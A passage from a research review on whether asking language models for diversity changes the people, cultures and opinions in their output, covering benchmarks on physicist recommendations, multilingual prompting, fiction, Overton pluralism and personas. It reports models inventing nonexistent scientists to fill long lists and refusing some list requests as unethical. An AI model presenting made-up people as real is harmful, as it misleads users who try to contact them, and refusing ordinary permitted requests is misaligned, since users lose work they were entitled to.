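3. They give the model all the critiques as a list and ask it to rewrite the answer. They sample several drafts.
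4. They show the model all the drafts and ask which is most diverse and which best answers the question. After several votes, the draft with the most votes becomes the final answer.

One of the paper's examples starts with the request "Name some ceos that inspire you." Flan-PaLM first named Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. One critique was that the answer mentioned only two of the world's thousands of CEOs. Others were that both were white men and that the answer should include people from Asia, Africa, Europe and South America. The final answer kept Zuckerberg and Gates and added eight others, including Tim Cook, Elon Musk, Mary Barra, Ginni Rometty, Sundar Pichai and Satya Nadella.

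The new list is more diverse than the first, with two women and two people of Indian descent. But eight of the ten are still men, and all ten made their names at American companies, even though one critique had asked for CEOs from four other continents. The averages fit this example. With the worked examples, the method raised gender entropy from 0.02 to 0.49 and ethnicity entropy from 0.04 to 1.08, but the average max-gap for gender was still 0.83, meaning that an answer typically remained more than four-fifths one gender.

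A small part of the gain comes from the model naming people more often, in 96% of answers instead of 26%. If the answers with names had stayed as one-sided as before, this change alone would have raised gender entropy to about 0.07 and ethnicity entropy to about 0.15. Longer lists probably explain more of the gain, since a list of ten people can be more varied than a list of two.

Lahoti and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which mattered. Using several critiques instead of one produced the largest gain, and voting added a little more. A second round of critique and revision narrowed the differences between the versions. The main drawback is that a single answer takes about 16 generations with five samples at each stage.

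The critiques also help explain why the plain request failed. Flan-PaLM could point out that a list of two white men was not diverse, and it could name Mary Barra and Satya Nadella, but it didn't use this knowledge when the instruction came before the answer.

A good method should also keep to what the user has specified. The researchers tested this by asking for groups such as female musicians, for which an ideal answer would contain only women but vary in ethnicity. The new method came closest. The plain request produced lists that were nearly all women but had little ethnic variety. The ordinary worked examples were the least reliable, because the model included men more often, probably by copying the mixed lists in those examples.

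### What human raters noticed

The researchers also showed people the default answer alongside an alternative and asked which had "greater diversity of the people and cultures represented" and which was more helpful. Three people rated each pair on a seven-point scale from −1.5 to 1.5, where positive scores favored the alternative. The 30 raters came from Southeast Asia, Latin America and Central Europe.

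Simply asking for diversity made little difference to the raters. They judged the two answers equally diverse in 80% of ratings, the answer written with the instruction more diverse in 12%, and the default more diverse in 8%, for an average score of 0.03. The new method without examples scored 0.84, and raters found its answers more diverse in 89.5% of ratings and more helpful in 91.8%.

This confirms that the entropy scores reflect differences people can see, but it is weaker evidence for the method than it looks. Most default answers named nobody, so almost any list of names would have seemed more diverse and more helpful. The ratings and entropy also rank versions of the new method differently, since adding examples raised entropy but lowered the average diversity rating from 0.84 to 0.71.

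On a second set of questions, on topics such as cities, foods and songs, the plain request again made no difference that the raters could detect. The new method scored 0.47 without examples and 1.09 with them.

### A hundred physicists

Flan-PaLM is now old, and it left three-quarters of such questions without a name, so it isn't much like current models. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested 22 newer models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Mistral, Grok and Gemini, on the more specialized task of recommending physicists. Their benchmark follows an earlier audit by Barolo and colleagues (2025), which found that models often recommended scientists who didn't exist and overrepresented researchers perceived as White.

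The basic prompt asked for leading physicists who had published in the journals of the American Physical Society (APS). Espín-Noboa and Méndez sent it to 20 of the models twice a day for 31 days, starting on December 19, 2025. They had less money for the two Gemini models, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro, and queried them over ten days in October 2025. If a model didn't return a usable list, they tried up to two more times.

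The researchers checked every name against APS publication records from 1893 to 2020. Factual accuracy is the share of names in a list that match an author in those records. They calculated diversity and parity only for the matching names, so a model couldn't improve those scores by making up women's names.

The diversity tests all used the request for the 100 most influential physicists, since shorter lists give unstable percentages. Without any further instruction, 86% of the names matched a real author. Espín-Noboa and Méndez then added one of four kinds of instruction:

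- **General diversity:** a plain request for a diverse list.
- **Gender:** equal representation, or only scientists with female, male or gender-neutral names.
- **Ethnicity:** equal representation, or only scientists with names perceived as Asian, Black, Latino or White.
- **Prominence:** only scientists with more than 1,000 citations, or only those with fewer.

The table gives the direction of the main effects, averaged over the models.

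| Instruction | Who appears | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse, no group named | More gender diversity, no reliable gain in ethnicity or prominence | Often lower |
| Equal shares by gender | More gender diversity | Lower |
| Women only | More ethnic diversity | Lowest of the gender instructions |
| Men only | Little change | Still high |
| Equal shares by ethnicity | More ethnic diversity | Lower |
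| Fewer than 1,000 citations | More diversity | Lower |

### "Diverse" meant gender

The plain request worked better than it had on Flan-PaLM, at least for gender, but it didn't reliably make the lists more diverse by ethnicity, number of publications or number of citations. A user who typed "diverse" hoping for more Black or Latino physicists, or less famous ones, would probably have received more women instead.

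Among the constrained prompts that asked for equal shares, those requesting gender balance raised gender diversity, and those requesting ethnic balance raised ethnic diversity. Espín-Noboa and Méndez describe the effect of each request on the other attribute as limited, although they also report that gender-balanced prompts raised ethnic diversity somewhat. Someone who wants a list balanced in two respects would therefore do better to ask for both.

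Balanced prompts raised gender diversity but hardly changed gender parity, which can happen when a list goes from too few women to too many. If women are 15% of a field, a list with 5% women and a list with 25% women have the same parity, even though the second is much more diverse. In such a field, a list of only women has low parity.

Requests for gender-neutral names had little effect on which people the models named, probably because the models didn't follow the instruction. Such names are rare in the APS records, so a list that followed it would have looked very different from the default.

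### Accuracy and refusals

The loss of accuracy is the most serious problem, because a user may try to contact a recommended expert who doesn't exist. Asking only for women reduced accuracy more than any other gender instruction, and asking only for Black scientists reduced it more than any other ethnicity instruction. Asking only for men did little harm to accuracy.

One explanation is that the models can name fewer real women and Black physicists, and make up the rest to reach 100. Other benchmark results support this, since accuracy also fell when the prompt moved away from famous people without mentioning gender or ethnicity. The table compares the average results for several of these requests, with gender diversity measured as normalized entropy.

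| Request | Factual accuracy | Gender diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Top 5 physicists | 95% | 0.59 |
| Top 100 physicists | 86% | 0.61 |
| Senior scientists | 90% | 0.64 |
| Early-career scientists | 73% | 0.87 |
| Condensed matter and materials physics | 90% | 0.58 |
| Physics education research | 82% | 0.67 |

The request for early-career scientists didn't mention gender, but it produced the highest gender diversity in the table, along with the lowest accuracy. Only 15% of the real authors in those lists met the early-career criterion of at most ten years of publishing, whereas 80% of those recommended as senior scientists met theirs. Physics education research, where 32% of authors are women, shows a milder version of the same pattern. Accuracy therefore seems to fall when a request takes the model beyond the people who appear most in its training data, whether or not the request asks for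 diversity. In physics, a request for 100 women does that.

If this explanation is right, the downside should be smaller for shorter lists. A model that can't name 50 women in physics may still be able to name five. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tested diversity instructions only on lists of 100, so their results probably exaggerate the risk for someone who wants ten names.

The accuracy scores contain errors in both directions. A real physicist who published only outside APS journals, or who began publishing after 2020, is marked wrong. A recommended name is marked correct if it is similar enough to any APS author's name, so an invented physicist with a common name can pass. These errors may affect some groups more than others, because surnames are less varied in some groups and because the newest physicists, whom the records omit, may be more diverse.

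All four kinds of instruction also led to more refusals and slightly fewer usable lists. Without a diversity instruction, models refused mostly because a request made no sense, such as one for physicists similar to a politician, but with one they more often called the request unethical. One model called selecting scientists by "perceived Black names" a form of racial profiling, and another objected in similar terms to "perceived white names."

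The wording may have caused some of these refusals. Few users would ask for scientists with names perceived as Black, and the refusals were specifically about inferring race from a name. A request for "Black physicists" might have been refused less often. The refusal counts are also uncertain. The researchers found possible refusals by searching for 39 expressions, including ordinary ones such as "because." Several Llama models have high refusal rates even though nearly all of their requests ended in a usable list. The rise in refusals is more credible than the absolute rate.

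All 22 models date from 2025 or earlier. The drop in accuracy is the result most likely to differ in newer models, because it depends on how many lesser-known scientists a model can correctly name. The narrow effect of the word "diverse" depends on how a model interprets an instruction, so there is less reason to expect better recall alone to change it.

### More randomness and web search

Users who want variety can also raise the temperature, which makes sampling more random. Espín-Noboa and Méndez tried seven temperatures from 0 to 2. At higher temperatures, the names varied more from one list to the next, but gender diversity, ethnic diversity and parity stayed about the same. In most models, higher temperatures also produced more unusable lists and more names that matched no real author.

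One would expect this if the names just below the most famous physicists in a model's ranking come from the same groups. Sampling more randomly would then replace one well-known man with a slightly less well-known man. A hundred users might see more distinct names between them, which would improve coverage of individuals but not of groups.

Espín-Noboa and Méndez also let the two Gemini models search the web before answering, using their built-in search. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, but gender and ethnic diversity fell, and the recommended scientists had more similar careers. The researchers suggest that search favors people who are prominent online, who tend to be senior and to work in richer countries.

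Adding search to a diversity instruction rarely improved representation and mostly produced fewer usable lists, even though a model that can't recall enough women in physics could look them up. When models were asked for only Black scientists, search reduced accuracy and increased the number of repeated names. It improved gender diversity when they were asked for equal ethnic shares or only Latino scientists, but the researchers found no consistent benefit. These results come from two models with one kind of search. A system that searched a database of scientists instead of the open web might do much better.

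Of the options in the benchmark, only changing the instruction had a meaningful effect on diversity. None improved factual accuracy and parity together.

### The country in the prompt

A user may also change who appears in a list without meaning to. Sánchez-Guzmán, Eberhard and colleagues examined this in *Whose Name Comes Up? III* (May 2026), a follow-up that covers 43 models and six disciplines, from biology to sociology. They varied the ordinary details of a request and measured how much each detail affected the result. They didn't test diversity instructions.

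Each prompt told the model that it was either a PhD student looking for an advisor or a director looking for people to hire, in Canada, Ecuador, Germany, Japan or South Africa. The prompt asked for one, five or ten professors, either junior or senior, in a given subfield. The researchers wrote 2,160 prompts across English, German and Spanish and sent each one to every model ten times, for 928,800 queries. They checked the answers against a database of 6.7 million scholars.

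They then estimated how much of the variation in each measure was due to each detail. The table shows three of the details and the choice of model.

| Source of variation | Gender diversity | Ethnic diversity | Geographic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country in the prompt | 4% | 24% | 31% |
| Number of names requested | 1% | 1% | 9% |
| Language of the prompt | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Choice of model | 3% | 2% | 2% |

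The country had a much larger effect on ethnic and geographic diversity than the choice among 43 models did. The language had almost no effect, so a request in Spanish from Germany would produce much the same mix of people as the same request in English. Country, discipline, subfield and seniority each explained only 3% to 4% of the variation in gender diversity, and 83% remained unexplained.

Prompts set in Japan produced the least ethnically and geographically diverse lists and the most cited scholars. The low diversity is not necessarily a fault, because a student in Japan who needs an advisor may well want people who work there. The models were better at finding local scholars for Japan than for Germany. For Ecuador, the share of scholars based in the country was about 30 percentage points lower than for Germany. Some of the diversity in lists for smaller research communities may therefore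 come from the models' failure to find local scholars.

A diversity instruction tested only with prompts set in the United States may not have the same effect with prompts set in Japan, where the default list is more homogeneous and there is more room to diversify it.

Asking for more names produced lists that were closer to the population in gender, ethnicity and prominence, almost by definition, because a single recommendation can't be diverse. But longer lists also contained more people who didn't fit the request. Asking for five scholars instead of one lowered the share who worked in the right discipline by about 30 percentage points, and asking for ten lowered it by about 42.

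## Does asking for diversity widen the cultures and viewpoints in the output?

Output can become more varied in three ways. A model that lists television series may name more items, such as ten series instead of four, even if all of them are American. The items may come from more categories, such as five countries instead of one. Or each category's share of the list may move closer to its share in a reference population. Tests of diversity instructions on cultural and opinion questions usually find more items and sometimes more categories, but they almost never compare the categories' shares with those in a population.

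### Historical figures, television series and cities

*Growing a Tail* is an early test of this kind. Between July 2023 and February 2024, the researchers asked eight models, including GPT-4, Gemini and Claude 1.3, for three influential people from the nineteenth century, three good television series and three cities worth visiting. They asked each model each question ten times, which gave up to 30 answers per question. They then repeated the questions with "answer from diverse perspectives" added before or after. For the six models with a programming interface, they also raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1. For a human comparison, they used the answers of the first ten people who replied to each question on X.

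By default, the six models named an average of 4.3 different historical figures in 30 answers, most often Darwin, Marx and Lincoln. The ten people named 25 different figures in 28 answers. The table gives the entropy of the answers in bits, averaged over the six models except in the last two rows.

| Condition | Historical figures | Television series | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, temperature 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
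| Instruction before the question | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| Instruction after the question | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Temperature 1 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| Instruction before, temperature 1 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Instruction after, temperature 1 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |
| Six models pooled, instruction after, temperature 1 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Ten people | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.7 |

At the low temperature, the instruction lowered entropy in three of the six comparisons. But the entropy scores for narrow output are not very reliable. The six models named 5.2 different cities on average by default, so their average entropy could be at most log₂ 5.2, or 2.4 bits, but the table lists 2.9 bits. The researchers had added a small count for every answer that appeared anywhere else in the experiment, which inflates entropy most for the narrowest output.

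The number of different answers is easier to interpret. The instruction alone raised it from 4.3 to between 5.3 and 6.7 for historical figures, and from 5.2 to 7.0 for cities. A higher temperature alone raised it to 7.8 for historical figures and 9.8 for cities. Using both raised it to between 11 and 14 for each question. They probably work well together because the instruction can change which three cities are most likely, but most users still get the same three unless the temperature is also raised.

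The position of the instruction had no consistent effect. Putting it before the question raised entropy more in the chat versions of GPT-4 and Gemini, but the other six models mostly did better when it came after.

Pooling several models helped only when combined with the other measures. By default, the six models named only ten different historical figures in 180 answers, because they repeated each other's choices. With the instruction and the higher temperature, they named 37 figures, 66 series and 41 cities. The pooled entropy for television series exceeded the human score, but it came from 180 answers instead of 30. The human scores may also be too high, since people replied in a public thread and could see earlier answers and avoid repeating them.

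The instruction produced more items, especially at a higher temperature, but its effect on categories was uneven. The average number of countries in the city answers rose from 5 to 7 with the instruction, and to 10 or 11 when the temperature was also raised. The share of women among the historical figures rose from 17% to as much as 30%, but the share of non-Western figures stayed between 7% and 12%. Series from outside the United States, Canada and Britain never made up more than 3% of the television answers, even when the prompt asked for series "from diverse perspectives".

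The extra variety reduced accuracy only slightly, with error rates of 3% or less in every condition. A model is much less likely to run out of names when listing three famous people than when listing 100 physicists.

### The same question in three languages

A request for "diverse perspectives" doesn't specify whose perspectives to include. In *Multilingual Prompting for Improving LLM Generation Diversity*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested a more specific method. They wrote several versions of one question, each with a cue from a different culture, sent each version to the model separately, and merged the answers into one list.

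The simple cue was a sentence such as "You are a Chinese-speaking assistant." The detailed cue added a name, a birthplace and a favorite food, so the model answered as Huimin Chen, born in Beijing, who likes Peking duck. In multicultural prompting, every version of the question stayed in English, while in multilingual prompting the researchers also translated each version into the culture's language and translated the answers back. They used English, Chinese and Japanese, the three languages they speak.

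The researchers tested four models on 105 profession questions written by Lahoti and colleagues, requesting ten names per list. Each method produced three lists per question, so every comparison was between sets of 30 names. The plain request for diversity was "Please try to be as diverse as possible." Another method, step-by-step recall, showed the model its earlier names and asked for ten more. A third gave the model personas without a cultural background, such as a nightclub security guard.

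GPT-4o-mini labeled each name with a nationality, an ethnicity and a world region. In spot checks, it was right about 90% of the time. The table gives the average of the three entropies, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no cue | 0.315 | 0.314 | 0.311 | 0.325 |
| Plain request | 0.370 | 0.349 | 0.341 | 0.322 |
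| Temperature 1.3 | 0.344 | 0.345 | 0.357 | not reported |
| Personas without a culture | 0.335 | 0.338 | 0.312 | 0.334 |
| Step-by-step recall | 0.378 | 0.363 | 0.359 | 0.377 |
| Simple cue, in English | 0.360 | 0.402 | 0.377 | 0.380 |
| Simple cue, three languages | 0.415 | 0.426 | 0.402 | 0.427 |
| Detailed cue, in English | 0.378 | 0.390 | 0.409 | 0.382 |
| Detailed cue, three languages | 0.387 | 0.413 | 0.428 | 0.388 |

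The plain request raised entropy by 17% in GPT-4o and by about 10% in GPT-4o-mini and the larger Llama model, but did not raise it in the smallest model. The simple cue in three languages raised it by around 30% in all four models. The gap between the two was smaller for world regions, where the plain request raised GPT-4o from 0.190 to 0.250. That matched the detailed cue in three languages (0.249) but was below the simple one (0.281).

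Wang and colleagues conclude that multilingual prompting is the better way to increase diversity. It does score higher, but part of the gain comes from cultures the researchers chose when they wrote the prompts. A prompt in Japanese that calls the model a Japanese assistant will naturally produce more Japanese names. The score also doesn't show which cultures are still missing. Ten North Americans and twenty East Asians, with no Africans or Latin Americans, would score 0.31 for region, which is more than GPT-4o reached with any method.

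The method therefore mainly adds categories that someone has selected. Increasing the number of languages from three to five made the output of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini more diverse. Wang and colleagues did not compare the lists with the makeup of any profession or population, so the results don't show whether the method brings each group's share closer to its real one.

### Names that nobody could find

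Cultural cues can also lead a model to invent people. To measure this, Wang and colleagues took 105 names that GPT-4o-mini had labeled as Chinese from each of the four versions of their method. They paid 84 people in the United States to search for the names on Google and Wikipedia, with three people checking whether each name belonged to someone in the stated profession.

| Cue | Prompt in English | Prompt in Chinese |
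|---|---|---|
| Simple | 77 of 105 valid (73%) | 92 of 105 valid (88%) |
| Detailed | 85 of 105 valid (81%) | 97 of 105 valid (92%) |

With the simple cue in English, raters could not find anyone in that profession who matched more than a quarter of the Chinese names. Prompting in Chinese cut this to about one in eight. Some of the missing people may be real, since an English-speaking rater could easily miss a Chinese sculptor with no English-language press. If prompting in Chinese also produces more real people who are hard to find in English, its true advantage is larger than the table shows.

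Nobody checked if the people named in response to the plain request were real, so the study doesn't show whether that request's smaller gain in diversity came with fewer invented people.

### Contested social norms

Wang and colleagues also tested opinions. They used statements about social norms that between 25% and 75% of human annotators had agreed with, such as "You should not feel obligated to go to your family reunions." GPT-4o wrote four possible responses to each statement, two that agreed and two that disagreed, each with a different reason. The models had to choose one response.

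This test omits the plain request for diversity because a model that must pick one option has no set of answers to vary. Step-by-step recall has a similar problem, since asking for a different answer each time would make the model contradict its earlier choice.

For the other methods, the researchers collected three agree-or-disagree choices per statement and calculated their normalized entropy. A statement scores 0 if all three choices match and 1 if they split two to one, so the average score is the fraction of statements on which the model's choices split.

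| Method | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, no cue | 8% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Temperature 1.3 | 13% | 6% | 6% | 16% |
| Personas without a culture | 15% | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Simple cue, in English | 17% | 10% | 9% | 21% |
| Simple cue, three languages | 21% | 18% | 22% | 47% |
| Detailed cue, in English | 25% | 10% | 17% | 7% |
| Detailed cue, three languages | 25% | 19% | 22% | 47% |

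By default, GPT-4o made the same judgment all three times on 92% of these statements. Cultural cues tripled the number of statements on which its judgments split. But three people drawn at random from a population in which half agree with a statement would split 75% of the time. At the edges of the selected range, where 25% or 75% agree, they would still split 56% of the time. None of the methods reached 56% in any model.

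The smallest Llama model came closest, which could mean that it responds most to cultural cues or is less consistent across languages. Wang and colleagues tested for careless answers with ten questions per language that had only one sensible option, and this model got nine right in each of the three languages. Ten questions are too few to rule out inconsistency on more ambiguous statements.

More splits mean that both sides of a question now appear, but only a comparison with survey data could show whether the answers to Chinese prompts resemble the opinions of people in China.

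### Stories that stay alike

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, June 2026) tested a diversity instruction on fiction. It compared ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with amateur writers on Reddit. For each of 44 writing prompts, it used two short stories that different people had posted within 15 minutes of each other, so that neither writer was likely to have copied the other. Each model also wrote two stories per prompt.

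To measure similarity, judges compared a reference story with two candidates, all written for the same prompt, and picked the candidate whose themes, events and outcome were closer to the reference. Two groups of human annotators judged 100 such sets and agreed on 86% of them. Three automated methods, which agreed with the annotators 77% to 82% of the time, judged the rest.

When the reference story was by a model, the automated judge picked the same model's other story as the closer match in 80% to 90% of cases for most models and 74% for Kimi K2.5. When the reference was by a person, the judge picked the other person's story only 31% of the time, so it usually found a person's story closer to a model's than to another person's. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that the largest models write a kind of average story, which moderately resembles many human stories but lacks what distinguishes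 them from each other.

The models then took turns writing stories in groups. Each model saw all the earlier stories in its group, including those by other models, and received a strong diversity instruction: "Try to make it as different from previous stories as possible." This setup removes one of the main obstacles to variety across conversations, which is that a model normally can't see the stories it needs to differ from.

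Each model's stories became somewhat less alike, but they were usually still more similar to each other than to other models' stories. Stories from different models also remained much closer to one another than to human-written stories. A higher temperature made little difference, except in one model at an early stage of post-training.

This is good evidence that the instruction didn't make the models' plots as varied as human ones, but it doesn't show how much their variety changed, because the judge only ranks stories. If all the models' stories became more varied but were still closer to each other than to any human story, the rankings would hardly change. The researchers also used their least accurate judge for this experiment, and the human stories all had at least 100 upvotes, which may favor unusual plots. Even so, the human writers weren't told to be different and had probably not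 seen each other's work.

The kinds of story changed much less than the stories themselves. A count of items would have made the instruction look completely successful, because every new story is a new item.

### How many opinions can a model list?

Opinions may be easier to vary than plots, because a model can list several in one answer. In *How Far Can We Extract Diverse Perspectives from Large Language Models?*, Hayati, Lee and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and other models for as many opinions as possible "from different people" about statements such as "It's good to be a hard worker." For each opinion, the model had to agree or disagree with the statement, give a reason, and name the criteria behind it, such as productivity or family life.

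Asking for criteria made the weaker models' reasons more varied. When the prompt included a worked example with ten opinions, GPT-3's score rose from 0.19 to 0.27 on a 0-to-1 measure of how much the reasons for a social norm differed in meaning, while GPT-4's hardly changed, from 0.388 to 0.392. Without an example, asking for criteria made GPT-4's reasons less varied. Both kinds of prompt requested many opinions from different people, so the comparison doesn't measure how much such a request changes the default output.

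The researchers developed step-by-step recall to find out when a model stops producing new ideas. They started with a single opinion and kept asking for more, up to 20 in total. GPT-4 then grouped criteria with similar meanings, so that "joy" and "happiness" counted once. Two annotators accepted about 81% of its groups.

For a typical social norm, the 20 opinions contained eight distinct criteria for agreeing and seven for disagreeing. Debate topics from an online forum gave about the same result. For arguments about whether a text counted as hate speech, the typical numbers were only four for agreeing and five for disagreeing, and asking for more opinions mostly produced repetition. Story continuations yielded 20 distinct criteria, with no sign of a limit. Asking for more viewpoints is therefore most useful on subjects where many distinct viewpoints exist.

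Paid crowd workers also wrote as many opinions as they could. One worker usually came up with fewer criteria than GPT-4, but two together matched or exceeded it. The table compares GPT-4's opinions on a statement with those of all the workers combined.

| Distinct criteria per statement | Workers | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Social norms, agree | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| Social norms, disagree | 10.0 | 7.9 |
| Debate topics, agree | 10.6 | 7.9 |
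| Debate topics, disagree | 11.0 | 8.3 |

This gap is much smaller than the one for stories, which suggests that a model can supply many sides of an argument if the prompt asks for them. But the workers were mostly white people with bachelor's degrees, so they may not represent the full range of human viewpoints. The models' most common reasons for disagreeing with a norm were freedom and autonomy, whereas the workers most often mentioned personal growth.

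Hayati and colleagues show gains in items and categories but state that they did not compare the opinions with those of real people. Their worked example had five opinions on each side, which encourages an even split whatever the public thinks. If 90% of people agree with a statement, a list of five reasons for and five against may be informative, but it is a poor guide to how many people hold each view.

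### Does one answer cover the reasonable views?

A long list of opinions can still omit one that millions of people hold. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) introduced the term Overton pluralism for the goal of including all reasonable answers to a question in a single response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable. In the paper, an answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree" with it.

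Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned this into a measurement. If $W(x)$ is the set of reasonable views on question $x$, the Overton coverage of a model's answer is the fraction of those views that it represents:

$$\text{Overton coverage} = \frac{\text{views in } W(x) \text{ that the answer represents}}{\text{all views in } W(x)}$$

Unlike coverage over many separate responses, this is a property of one answer.

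To find the views, the researchers recruited 1,208 people representative of the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Participants wrote their opinions on three of 60 questions, voted on other people's statements, and rated how well answers from eight models represented their own perspective. The researchers grouped people who had voted alike, and counted a group's view as represented if its members rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average.

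For example, participants held six views on gun control. An answer that represented only the call for stricter laws (61% of participants) and one mixed position (5%) would have an Overton coverage of 2/6, or 0.33. A weighted version, which weights each view by the share of participants who hold it, would give 0.66.

The eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. An answer that satisfied the holders of only one view per question would have scored 0.17, so the typical answer represented a little more than two views out of six. When a view counted as represented if any of the eight models represented it, the score rose to 0.69, which resembles the benefit of pooling in *Growing a Tail*.

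These results come from answers to ordinary questions, with no instruction to be diverse. They also depend on whether people feel represented, which is a stricter test than whether an answer mentions their view. A gun owner may not feel represented by a neutral sentence about gun owners' concerns.

In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) compared small models' answers with and without an explicit request for several perspectives. Each situation they tested had between five and more than ten reference views. A program estimated how strongly each answer implied each reference view, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers also trained the same models to cover the reference views without being told to in the prompt.

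| Model | No request | Request for perspectives | Trained, no request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.5 | 24.1 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.6 | 27.2 | 46.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 17.4 | 21.2 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 21.0 | 27.3 | 47.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | not tested | 34.0 | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | not tested | 39.2 | not tested |

Asking for diversity raised scores by between 22% and 64%, which is more than Fu and colleagues suggest when they call the gains marginal, and it takes almost no effort. But the scores remained low, and GPT-5.4, a much stronger model, reached only 39.2 with the request. The researchers didn't test GPT-5.4 without it, so we can't tell from this experiment how much a request helps a recent large model.

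The trained models' lead probably exaggerates what training can do in general, because they learned from the same kind of reference views that the test used. On an adapted version of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' benchmark, with an AI judge, the trained Qwen3-8B scored 0.428, compared with 0.337 for the untrained version and 0.441 for GPT-5.4 when those two were asked for diversity. Training still helped Qwen3-8B considerably, but the trained model no longer beat GPT-5.4.

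An AI model wrote most of the reference views and people reviewed them. Another model added more where a situation had fewer than five. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that any such set depends on who proposed the views and who judged them defensible. It also pairs coverage with validity, the fraction of the generated views that belong to the reference set. If people hold six views on a question and a model lists ten, four of which match, its coverage is 4/6, or 0.67, and its validity is 4/10, or 0.4. If a model responds to "give diverse perspectives" by adding positions that nobody holds, the number of viewpoints rises, but its coverage stays the same and its validity falls.

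Models may cover a range of views better within one answer than across many. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* reexamined the loss of variety that researchers had reported after post-training. It found that much of the loss came from removing unhelpful answers and from combining, in one longer response, information that the original model had spread over several. On this account, post-training already encourages answers that include a range of views, but it doesn't help when many users each want a single view.

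None of these tests shows that asking for diversity makes the mix of opinions in the output match a population's more closely. Overton coverage is designed to count a view with 5% support as much as one with 61%. The weighted version penalizes an answer more for omitting a popular view, but it doesn't measure how much space each view gets. Reproducing a population's mix of opinions over many responses is called distributional pluralism. *Where Models Concentrate and Humans Spread* proposes measuring it by locating model outputs within the spread of human responses, without defining groups or opinions in advance.

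Other parts of the prompt may also affect the range of views in the output. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* split people's free-form answers into separate claims and measured how many of those claims models covered. Coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's own belief. If this also happens when the prompt asks for several perspectives, people who state their opinion first will get a narrower answer to the same request.

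## Does having the model answer as members of different groups work better?

In what researchers call persona prompting, a user chooses the speakers and has the model answer as each of them, instead of asking it for diversity. Someone who wants ten views on immigration writes ten prompts, such as "You are a Hispanic woman," and sends each in a separate conversation. The cultural cues in multilingual prompting are a simple version of the same idea.

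The main advantage of personas is that the user, rather than the model, sets the mix of speakers. If 51% of a population are women, the user can specify a woman in 51% of the prompts, and the share will match whatever the model's defaults. Because the variety comes from the prompts, it also doesn't matter that separate conversations share no memory. Even rare combinations of traits appear at the right rate if the user draws the personas from census records.

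A representative set of personas can still give unrepresentative answers. The answers need to resemble the real group's, and personas from the same group need to disagree with each other about as much as real members do. Persona prompting often makes answers somewhat more like the real group's, but it reproduces disagreement within the group poorly.

### Personas and a model trained on each group

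*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, January 2026) compared persona prompting with fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of texts, in the small model Phi-3 Mini. For persona prompting, the researchers added a short instruction to answer from a group's perspective. For fine-tuning, they used OpinionGPT, an existing set of Phi-3 versions trained on Reddit forums such as r/AskAGerman. The ten groups included women, Germans and conservatives. Each version answered each of 193 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of values and beliefs, 500 times.

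Personas brought the model's answers closer to the real group's for all ten groups except liberals. Fine-tuning did so for all ten, and it helped more than personas for eight of them. Personas made the answers vary even less than the model's ordinary answers, which already varied less than people's. Fine-tuning increased the variation, often beyond the real group's, so it overstated how much the group's members disagree. Liberals and conservatives were the only groups for which the answers varied too little under both methods.

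A persona can bring a model's answers closer to a group's while making them less varied. Suppose real Germans mostly answer around 7 on a ten-point scale, and the model's default is 4. A German persona that always answers 7 matches them much better than the default does, but it shows none of the variation among real Germans.

Williams and colleagues also checked whether answers to different questions were correlated as they are in the real survey. For example, groups that put more weight on family might also put more on respect for authority. On a scale where 1 means the correlations match perfectly, personas scored 0.16 and the fine-tuned versions 0.09, whereas two random halves of the survey matched each other at 0.999. Neither method came close to reproducing the real correlations, at least with a small model and single-trait personas.

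### How personas flatten groups

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared the answers of models given personas with those of 3,200 people in the United States. It covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age, disability, and race and gender combined. In July and August 2023, the researchers told GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Wizard Vicuna to "Speak from the perspective of" each identity. They collected 100 free-text answers per identity from each model and from people, to questions such as what it is like to be a woman in American society.

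All four models gave less varied answers than people did, on every question and by nearly every measure. When the researchers placed the answers on a five-point scale, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically fell on only three of the points. When answering as non-binary people, the models often described the same difficulty, that other people ignored their pronouns. Non-binary participants gave more complicated accounts, including one from a person who uses both "he" and "they."

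The researchers also asked people to imitate groups they did not belong to, and tested whether the personas were closer to these imitations or to the group's own answers. For the question about life in America, they made 24 comparisons per identity, using four models and six measures of similarity. The White persona was significantly closer to the imitations in 23 comparisons, the persona with impaired vision in 18, and the non-binary persona in 16. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border." The researchers did not find that personas were closer to the imitations when judging whether a message was toxic.

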